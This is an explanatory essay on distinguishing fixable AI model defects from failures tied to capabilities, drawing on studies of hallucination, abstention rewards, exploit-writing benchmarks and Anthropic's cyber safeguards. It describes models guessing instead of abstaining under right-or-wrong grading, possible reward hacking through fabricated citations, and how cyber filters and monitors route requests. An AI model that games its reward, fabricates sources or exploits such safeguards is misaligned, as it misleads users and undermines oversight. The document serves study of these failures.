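# How to tell fixable defects in AI models from failures tied to their capabilities

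## What makes a model failure fixable or intrinsic

A failure mode of an AI model is a recurring kind of wrong or harmful behaviour. For example, a chatbot has a failure mode if it invents court cases whenever a lawyer asks for precedents, but not if it invents a case only once. Some failure modes are fixable, and developers can remove them by changing the training data or adding a check to the software around the model. Others are intrinsic, meaning that they come with an ability that makes the model useful, so removing the failure also removes some of the ability. Another round of retraining will mostly waste a company's time if the failure is intrinsic, and the company has to restrict who uses the model, contain the damage or give up the ability.

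Most of the models at issue are large language models, programs that generate text in small units (tokens, roughly words or pieces of words) by computing at each step which token is likely to come next. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token across a huge body of text. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better. Post-training then makes the model useful and well behaved by giving it example answers to imitate and reward scores for good responses. A model's training objective is the quantity that training pushes it to improve, whether prediction accuracy or a reward score. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026 by the large AI developer Anthropic, describes the usual sequence of pretraining on web text, other datasets and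 text from other models, followed by post-training toward a published statement of the values the company wants the model to have.

Users usually access a model through ordinary software that supplies instructions, connects the model to tools, retries failed steps and filters requests. With Opus 5, for example, a detector screens the model's internal activity on all traffic for signs of a cyberattack and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which decides whether to block it.

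Only this outer layer contains lines of code that a programmer could find at fault. The code that runs the model mostly multiplies and adds, and it works correctly even when the output is false. The false output comes from the weights, which also contribute to many other behaviours, so retraining against one failure can disrupt something that worked. Developers can't confirm that the failure is gone by inspecting the new weights, so they have to run the model many times and count how often it still fails.

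### The definition and a worked case

An exact definition therefore has to deal in rates. Let M be the set of models that developers could obtain by applying the permitted repairs within a given budget. For each model m in M, let C(m) be its score on the capability in question and F(m) the rate at which it shows the failure. The lowest failure rate that developers can reach while keeping capability of at least c is then

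F*(c) = the minimum of F(m) over all m in M with C(m) ≥ c.

Given a tolerance t, the failure is a fixable defect at capability c if F*(c) ≤ t, and a capability-intrinsic failure otherwise.

Suppose M has three members, the tolerance is 2% and the job calls for a capability of 80.

| Model | Capability | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10% |
| B | 80 | 1% |
| C | 60 | 0% |

Models A and B both meet the capability requirement of 80. The lower of their failure rates is B's 1%, so F*(80) = 1% and the failure is fixable. Model A fails ten times as often, but developers know how to make a qualifying model that fails less. If B did not exist, perhaps because nobody had yet thought of the training method that produces it, only A would qualify. F*(80) would rise to 10%, and the failure would become intrinsic even though A had not changed. Model C does not affect F*(80), despite its 0% failure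 rate, because it is not capable enough. It would qualify for a user who needs a capability of only 60, so F*(60) is 0% with or without B.

The formula implies that F*(c) never falls as the required capability c rises, because raising c can only shrink the set of qualifying models. Allowing more repairs never increases F*(c), because it can only enlarge M.

The definition also means that testing models can show that a failure is fixable but not that it is intrinsic. Investigators can test only some of the models in M, so the lowest failure rate they find is an upper bound on F*(c). A single model like B is enough to show that the failure is fixable. If they find only models like A, a model like B may not have been built yet, so calling the failure intrinsic remains a guess unless there is a mathematical proof.

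Even a model that appears to be a clean counterexample needs many trials. At 95% confidence, zero failures in 50 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 6%, and it takes about 150 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 2%. The best result among many candidates is also probably due in part to luck, so the chosen model should be tested again on new trials.

### What the verdict depends on

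The formula makes explicit several choices that people usually leave unstated: how to describe the failure, which repairs to permit, what budget to set, what failure rate to tolerate and what to count as the capability. *It's Not the Size* (Cho, 2026) gives a small example in which most of these choices matter. Cho tested three language models of two to three billion weights, tiny by current standards, on 24 tasks under three conditions: the bare prompt, the prompt inside simple wrapper tags, and a four-stage pipeline in which the model planned, wrote, checked its output and tried again if the check failed. For Gemma 4 E2B, the pipeline raised full successes from 16 to 20 of the 21 tasks that needed no web search, though three of the four rescued tasks had merely timed out before.

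The remaining task asked for a report of at most 500 characters, and Gemma failed it in every condition. In the pipeline, it wrote 542 characters and then miscounted them as within the limit. Cho classifies violations of numerical limits as a "model limit", meaning the surrounding software can't fix them.

That verdict holds for Gemma with those repairs, but a few lines of ordinary code that count the characters and send back drafts that are too long would probably overturn it. Cho later suggests a rule-based check of this kind. Other models also put the verdict in doubt, because Qwen3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 both passed the task in the same pipeline. They are clean counterexamples if the capability in question is writing a short report, but not if it is Gemma's overall success in the pipeline, since Qwen passed 18 of the 21 tasks there and Llama 16. The verdict also depends on how the failure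 is described. "Gemma cannot keep to a character limit" is too broad, because on a different task with a limit of 200, it wrote 248 characters without the planning stage and 193 with it. Cho ran each task once, with one scorer, so the scores are shaky, but the way the verdict changes with these choices does not depend on them.

A failure can be described so narrowly that any patch will fix it ("invents this particular court case") or so broadly that none will ("is sometimes wrong"). Budget matters because repairs take resources. Cho's pipeline needed two to three times as much computing per answer, which a phone or a cheap service may not have. Tolerance matters too, since a user who will accept one failure in fifty from a summariser may not accept one in ten thousand from software that checks drug doses. In the toy case, tightening the tolerance from 2% to 0.5% changes the failure from fixable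 to intrinsic, even though none of the three models changes. A verdict of "fixable" or "intrinsic" is therefore of little use unless it comes with the description, budget and tolerance behind it.

### Architecture, objective and capability

Much of the disagreement about which failures are intrinsic is about which repairs count, especially whether rebuilding the model from scratch does. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the research on faulty reasoning and collects examples that show why this matters.

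Some failures depend on the model's architecture. For example, language models give too much weight to the order of information in a prompt. Song and colleagues list causal masking as one of the causes. This standard design feature lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, which tilts the model toward order effects whatever the training data contain. Models have trouble counting letters partly for a similar reason, since they receive text already split into tokens rather than as individual letters.

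Other failures depend on the training objective. A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot supply "B is A", a failure called the reversal curse. The studies in the survey attribute it to training models only to predict later words from earlier ones. BERT, an older model that learned by filling in blanks with text on both sides, does not have the problem. This is good evidence about the cause, but BERT is not a clean counterexample for a chatbot because, like model C in the toy case, it was never built to write at length.

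An investigator who has to keep the existing architecture will call order bias intrinsic, but one who can replace it might not. Whether the reversal curse is called intrinsic depends similarly on whether the investigator can change the training objective. Allowing more kinds of repair does not help when a failure depends on the capability itself, because the harmful behaviour is the useful ability used for another purpose.

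Song and colleagues divide failures somewhat differently, into three classes. Fundamental failures appear across many tasks and usually stem from the model's architecture or training. Application-specific limitations belong to one domain, such as keeping track of what other people believe or planning what a robot can physically do. Robustness issues occur when a model that seems competent fails after a change that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question or renaming the variables in a program. The classes overlap, so confirmation bias, for example, counts as fundamental because of its origin but shows up in use as a robustness issue.

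A failure belongs in the fundamental class when it occurs across many applications and its cause has been traced. Models miscount in many applications, even when trained to reason at length, and several studies trace the errors to tokens and to the way models encode position. The evidence is thinner for other failures. Song and colleagues also call it fundamental when a model knows two facts but fails to combine them, yet they concede that the root-cause analysis is incomplete, so that classification rests mostly on how widely the failure occurs.

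A failure can be "fundamental" in this sense without being intrinsic to a capability. Neither a failure's breadth nor a traced cause measures F*(c), and the survey describes repairs for the reversal curse that leave the architecture unchanged, such as adding reversed versions of facts to the training text. Peiyang Song's own explanation in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* was that "scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures". That claim covers only one repair, making the model bigger, and in the same answer Song named several others that might work, including new architectures.

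### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The clearest example of a failure intrinsic to a capability comes from computer security. Software contains mistakes that let an outsider crash it or take it over. A model that finds these mistakes helps attackers as much as it helps the maintainers who fix them.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It attributed the model's security skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning,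 and wrote that the capabilities that make such models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them invaluable for defence.

Finding a software flaw and writing an exploit, the input or program that turns the flaw into a break-in, are different skills. Fixing software seems to need only the first, so one might hope to keep that skill in a model without the second. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, treats the two separately. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend on tests that mostly measure exploit writing, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. It is unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws, partly because Anthropic was also paying for up to $100 million worth of searching. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives exploit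 writing as a primary reason Anthropic restricted the model's release. It reports that Mythos Preview took full control of the target program with 21 of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, while no other model did so with any of them under the same conditions.

But defenders need exploits too. Epoch AI points out that a working exploit helps confirm that a suspected flaw is real, so a model that can write one raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are urgent. A model without this skill would give maintainers a longer and less reliable list of suspected flaws.

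Claude Opus 5 comes close to being an experiment on whether the two skills separate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company deliberately avoided training it, or its predecessor Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. The system card compares both with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with the safeguards switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: share of targets where the model scored at all | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
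| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |

OSS-Fuzz asks the model to find a flaw in open-source software and then exploit it, while the other two tests start from known flaws. Opus 5 finds flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but exploits them less often, so the two skills are partly separate. But neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 had cyber training, and exploits on ExploitBench still rose from 2 to 99 as general ability improved. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking a small, weakly defended one. The model completed one such attack from start to finish in eight of ten attempts, though there were no human defenders.

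The table also shows that whether a model passes depends heavily on the choice of test. OSS-Fuzz had about 830 targets, so Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would both stay within a 2% ceiling on complete exploits there, but both would far exceed it on Firefox.

According to ITPro, Anthropic also "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities when training Opus 4.7, which it released after Mythos Preview. A lower cyber score alone would not show that this worked. Tests would also have to show that the model kept its coding ability, since otherwise it may be another model C.

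Anthropic's main repair is a set of safeguards outside the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards around it. Fable 5 passes cyber questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. The filters on Opus 5 let anyone search source code for flaws but block the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic's reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Security professionals can apply for access with fewer blocks under a scheme that has had three tiers since October 2026.

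If the permitted repairs include restricting who may ask, they can reduce the harm while vetted defenders keep the ability. Retraining alone seems unlikely to achieve this. A maintainer and a thief can send the same request about the same code, and the same answer helps both. If nothing in the request distinguishes them, better training will not enable the model to tell them apart.

### Four criteria

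Security is unusual because the argument comes from the task itself. Glitch tokens, at the other extreme, are the clearest fixable case. They are vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in a model's training data, so the model handles them erratically. For most failures, which lie in between, nobody can list the members of M, let alone test them all, and there is no established standard for what to do instead. Song and colleagues call even the research on reasoning failures alone "fragmented", and the four criteria used here as working tests come from scattered practice.

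A failure may be intrinsic if it follows from the training objective, in which case other models trained toward the same objective will tend to share it. A failure rate that falls steadily as capability grows suggests that better models will stop failing this way without special effort. If independently trained models share the failure, one developer's mistake is an unlikely explanation. Investigators can also attempt a targeted repair, then test again with inputs revised to get around it. This matters most for failures such as prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or document. A repair that holds up, or an independent model that has the capability without the failure, is a clear counterexample to the claim that the capability brings the failure with it. Evidence from the objective and from the trend in failure rates is less direct,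 but it is often the only evidence available about models that have not been trained yet.

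## Does the failure follow from the training objective?

Developers can't tell what caused a failure by looking at a model's weights, but they know its training objective because they chose it. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend starting from the objective. If a model that does well on the objective would show the failure, more training toward the same objective probably won't remove it.

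To test whether a failure follows from the training objective, investigators first write down the objective, including the later stages of training and any penalty terms. They then work out how a model that scores well on it would handle the inputs that trigger the failure. From this they derive a prediction that could turn out to be false, preferably one that rival explanations don't make. Finally, they change the objective, hold everything else fixed and check whether the failure changes.

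Anyone with access to a model can take the first three steps, but the last requires retraining, which outside researchers often can't do. Their case then depends heavily on whether they predicted the failure in advance, because people can easily blame almost any failure on next-word prediction after it has happened.

### Predicting failures from next-word prediction

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of a failure that follows from the training objective. Next-word prediction rewards a model for learning which word sequences are common. They reasoned that this would affect a model's accuracy even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant, such as decoding a shift cipher. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the message has only one correct decoding, however odd it sounds.

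Their argument uses Bayes' rule. A language model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message matches the ciphertext, and the second measures how common that message is in text. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every message but one, and the second would make no difference. A real model's estimates are imperfect, so several candidates remain plausible and the model tends to favor the more common ones. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted more errors when the correct message was an unlikely piece of text.

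To test this, they took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the word order to make the least likely set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely messages correctly but only 13% of the unlikely ones. It once changed the invented name "Annathon" to the more familiar "Annabeth". Ku and colleagues give a starker example from letter counting, where GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. Counting 29 letters is no harder than counting 30, but 30 appears more often in text.

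By the same reasoning, models should do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. GPT-4 could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but went wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. Another possible explanation for the cipher errors is that models receive tokens rather than letters, but GPT-4 scored 99.9% when McCoy and colleagues tested its spelling on 1,000 words.

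These results are evidence about which inputs are harder for models, and McCoy and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models can't do the tasks. They mostly used plain prompts, and asking a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy substantially. They also analysed only next-word prediction and left post-training for later work, so their description of the training objective was incomplete.

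Testing OpenAI's o1 was a rough version of the fourth step, because the company had used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to reward scores, to train it to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the same tests on a preview version. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. o1 did much better than GPT-4 overall, but the gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely messages was no smaller.

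The effect of task frequency shrank much more. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, scoring 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letters of words and 100% with the first letters. The gap returned when McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder, and o1 also used far more tokens on some of the rare tasks. This fits their view that both next-word prediction and the later training shaped the model. But OpenAI had not published the details of o1's training and may have changed much else, so the results don't isolate the effect of the later training. Comparable tests on models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and the pattern may be weaker in current models.

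### Why pretraining produces false statements

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to the pretraining objective and proves a lower limit on how often they occur. That objective, cross-entropy, gives the model a loss of −log p̂(x) for each training text x, where p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to that text. The formula has no term for whether the text is true. Kalai and colleagues nonetheless assume that every training text is true, to show that errors arise even from perfect data.

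They compare generating statements with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. The test for this task draws half its statements from the training distribution, all of them valid, and half at random from a set of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier here. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

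err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on the half-and-half test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and erroneous.
- δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the 1/|E| threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to the same statements.

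The factor of 2 comes from the classifier's two possible mistakes. If it accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classification test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error. If the classifier rejects a true statement, the model has given that statement too little probability. When δ is small, the model gives the rejected statements about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The true ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest goes to false ones.

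For birthdays, each question has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. Suppose the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and δ is 1%. The model must then generate errors at least 20% − 0.5% − 1%, or about 18%, of the time.

The limit matters only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all those probabilities by a common factor would lower its cross-entropy. Once the model reaches a minimum, no such scaling can help, so the total probability it gives those statements matches their actual frequency. Statisticians call this match calibration.

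To find out which facts lead to errors, Kalai and colleagues consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The reasoning draws on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of observations seen only once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If many facts appear only once, that suggests many others never appear, and the model has no information about those.

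The 20% figure is a simplification for very large datasets. The full theorem subtracts three terms from it, which are δ, a term that depends on the number of wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the last term is about 12 percentage points, which reduces the guaranteed minimum error rate to below 8%. With 100 million, it is 1.5 points, and the guaranteed minimum is about 18% if δ is negligible.

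If the theory is right, models should rarely invent the capitals of countries, which training texts mention many times, but should often invent the birthdays of obscure people. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They also report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data.

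Invented references fit this explanation less well. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of the work published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that a published paper is usually mentioned several times, for example on its author's web page and in other papers' reference lists. The share of references that appear only once should therefore be low, yet models have often made references up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. This is compatible with their theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but it means that one-off facts do not explain every hallucination.

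The theorem also doesn't make hallucination unavoidable. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would also predict ordinary text badly, so its δ would be large and the theorem would allow an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, although others have made stronger claims based on proofs from computability theory. OpenAI says in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain.

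### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it has not fully done so because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so guessing gives the higher expected score whenever p is above 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

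Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, even though a benchmark is not itself a training objective. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, choosing by accuracy would favour OpenAI's o4-mini over its GPT-5-mini. o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, but its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

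Developers sometimes use the same rule directly as a reward. If the argument is right, abstention should then disappear. *KARL* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model received 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Training raised accuracy and eliminated abstention. A general lack of knowledge would not explain the loss of abstention, because the model was also getting more questions right.

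The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose that examiners want a model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t. They give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for an error. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 90% to a penalty of 9. With the 3-point penalty, answering at 80% confidence earns 0.2 points on average, while answering at 60% confidence loses 0.6.

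Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when that is harmless and abstain otherwise. For the Nature version, they tried this on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple repair, in which each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the repair reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, GPT-5's from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared about the headline score would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the repair raised all four models' scores, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

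This experiment changed the grading and the prompt but not the training. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the repair, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

### Changing the reward

Several groups have trained models on a reward that makes abstention worthwhile. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount r for "I don't know". Under this rule, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

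The table shows their results for Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with four possible answers. The thresholds follow from the formula.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

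The model behaved much as we would expect from its training objective. When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, answering had the higher expected reward at any confidence above 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess among four options, and the model never abstained. As Jha and colleagues raised the reward, it abstained more and made fewer errors. The overall trend is clear, though small differences between rows mean little because the test set had only about 100 questions.

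Whether this repair makes hallucination a fixable defect depends on what counts as the capability. Before training, and with no option to abstain, Qwen answered 67.5% of questions correctly and 32.5% wrongly. After training with the highest reward in the table, it abstained on 41% of questions, which cut errors by about 22 percentage points but also cut correct answers by almost 20. A user who needs 60% of questions answered correctly could therefore not use the repaired model. Abstaining on as many questions at random would have cut errors by about 13 points and correct answers by about 28, so the model had some limited ability to tell which answers were doubtful.

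If a model gives fewer correct answers after training to reduce hallucination, it may have lost knowledge, or it may have kept its knowledge and be declining to answer more often. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) separates these possibilities by testing the model both with and without permission to abstain. After training that rewarded either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. When it had to answer, it was about as accurate as before. If capability means what the model can answer when it has to, this is good evidence that developers can reduce hallucination without reducing capability.

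That experiment also shows why investigators need to write down the whole objective. An admission of uncertainty received the same reward as a correct answer, so a model could have received the full reward by admitting uncertainty on every question. The objective also included a KL penalty, which discouraged this by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The model could then raise its reward with the smallest penalty by keeping the answers it was confident about and replacing the doubtful ones with admissions of uncertainty.

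A fixed penalty builds in one level of caution, but a trivia game and a medical service need different levels. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training a single model to follow different stated confidence targets, much as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. The method largely preserved the model's general capabilities. Hallucination therefore follows partly from the objectives developers have used, and they can reduce it by choosing different ones.

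### Three strengths of "follows from"

People use "follows from the objective" for three claims of different strength. The strongest is that every model with the best possible score on the objective shows the failure. A weaker claim is that models trained on finite data typically show it, even though a perfect model would not. The weakest is that one training run produced the failure, but another run with the same objective could have avoided it. The repairs available to a developer who keeps the objective depend on which claim is true.

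| The failure occurs in | Example | What could remove it under the same objective |
|---|---|---|
| Every optimum | Guessing under right-or-wrong grading | Nothing, while the model remains unsure of some answers |
| Typical models trained on finite data | Invented birthdays after pretraining | More data on the facts concerned |
| One path through training | Never abstaining on open mathematics questions | A different starting point or training procedure |

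Guessing belongs in the first row because the argument applies regardless of what the model knows. If a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, a model that maximizes its score never abstains. Better search and larger models can reduce wrong guesses, but Kalai and colleagues note that some questions will always be unanswerable.

Hallucination after pretraining belongs in the second group. A perfect predictor would reproduce the training distribution exactly, so it would never make an error if, as Kalai and colleagues assume, that distribution contains none. They write in the Nature version that such a predictor would need infinite data. The cipher errors belong in this group too, because a model that had learned the cipher perfectly would do equally well on common and rare messages. Next-word prediction therefore doesn't require these failures, but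 it makes them likely in any model that developers can actually train.

The example in the third row comes from Jha and colleagues, who trained Granite-3.3-2B, another small model, on mathematics questions without answer options. They set the reward for abstaining at −0.25, so abstaining was worthwhile whenever the model's chance of being right fell below 37.5%. After training, the model was wrong on 34% of the questions and never abstained. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already produces occasionally, and before training this model had said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of the questions.

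Jha and colleagues then gave the model a different starting point by first training it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced 30% of the answers. The model abstained on 39% of the mathematics questions. They had lowered the reward for abstaining to −0.5, so the reward can't explain the increase. However, the model answered only 35% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% without the extra stage.

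Training can also get stuck at the opposite extreme. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on the medical questions, Granite ended up abstaining on all of them, although answering still had the higher expected reward whenever it was more than 65% likely to be right. *KARL* describes how this can happen. A common training method samples a group of answers to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so training repeatedly strengthens abstention. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the scores are the same and the model has nothing to learn from, so it never learns which questions it could have answered.

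Repeating the training from another starting point is a necessary check before attributing a failure to the objective, and even more so before attributing it to the model's capability. Without this check, someone who saw only the finished Granite models might conclude that small models can't abstain on mathematics or can't answer medical questions under a penalty.

### Does rewarding citations cause fabrication?

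Fabricated references are a harder case, partly because facts that appear only once do not explain them well. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested reward hacking as another explanation based on an objective. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it was supposed to measure. If the people or programs that rate answers prefer those with sources but don't check the sources, training may reward a model for inventing them.

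Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model. The study used 900 questions on US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure works, and a third had no correct citation. The study put these questions to three families of open models, using twelve checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. The checkpoints in each family were a base model and three later stages of post-training. An automated system checked whether the works the models cited existed.

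In Naboulsi's statistical model, the share of answers about obscure works that contain a fabricated citation rises from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage of post-training. Base models rarely cite anything, so their low figure doesn't show that they are more careful. In one family, only 5.3% of the base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% for the finished model.

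The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, fabrication rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models and fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points, or 33.5 without Naboulsi's correction to the citation checks. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect on the post-trained models, so length alone does not explain the rise.

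When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the difference was still 41.5 points. Post-trained models still fabricated more when asked for citations, but not all base models fabricated less. The base model of Qwen2.5-72B also fabricated more, and Naboulsi does not know why.

Naboulsi had also registered a more specific prediction. If training rewards fabrication, post-training should increase it most for obscure works, where a model probably can't recall the right reference but a plausible fake would pass. But fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known works. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, even by the more lenient of its two statistical standards, so the failed prediction was weak evidence. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance was 83%, and the estimated increase was slightly larger for well-known works.

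The study does not prove that reward is the cause, mainly because Naboulsi compared existing checkpoints and never changed a reward. Ordinary instruction-following could explain the prompt experiment's result equally well. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, and a model that supplies citations on request but cannot check them will fabricate some, even if no reward ever favoured fake ones.

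The timing of the rise also makes reward a less likely explanation. Most of it had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, and before the stages that trained on preferences or rewards. The examples may have favoured answers with many sources, but that would be a different cause and would need a different repair.

Naboulsi showed that a careless reward could encourage fabrication. A simple program that scored answers by the look of their citations, without checking whether the works existed, rated the post-trained model's answer above the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, so the program was mostly rewarding quantity. This shows that such a reward would favour the models that fabricate more, but not that the developers of these models used one.

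The measured rates are somewhat uncertain. In a hand-checked sample, about a fifth of the citations that the system marked as fabricated were real, and only Naboulsi labelled the sample. The models had between 8 and 72 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

Researchers would need the fourth step of the test to settle the question. For example, they could train two copies of one checkpoint on the same questions, rewarding one copy for every citation and the other only for citations that a checker had confirmed. If the first copy fabricated citations far more often, the reward would be a cause, and changing it would be a promising repair. If both fabricated equally often, developers would do better to look at the example answers or check citations outside the model.

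## What impossibility proofs show

Since only a proof can establish that a failure is intrinsic, people who claim that hallucination will never go away often cite a theorem. A correct theorem supports this claim only if it implies that F*(c), the lowest failure rate at the required capability, is above the tolerance.

### The diagonal argument

The best-known proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). It adapts a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) builds on this proof to argue that hallucination is intrinsic to language models.

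Xu and colleagues treat a model as a program that takes in a string of text and returns another. A function f gives the one correct answer to every input, and a model hallucinates if its answer differs from f on at least one input. The proof starts by listing the models as h0, h1, h2 and so on, with a separate entry for each model at each stage of its training. It then lists every possible input as s0, s1, s2 and so on, for example from the shortest to the longest. The answers form a table with one row per model:

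| | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| h1 | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| h2 | no | yes | **no** | yes |
| h3 | no | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer f | no | no | yes | yes |

The last step is to define the correct answers by reversing each entry on the diagonal. Model h0 is then wrong about s0, h1 is wrong about s1, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. More training doesn't help, because the better-trained version has its own row and diagonal entry.

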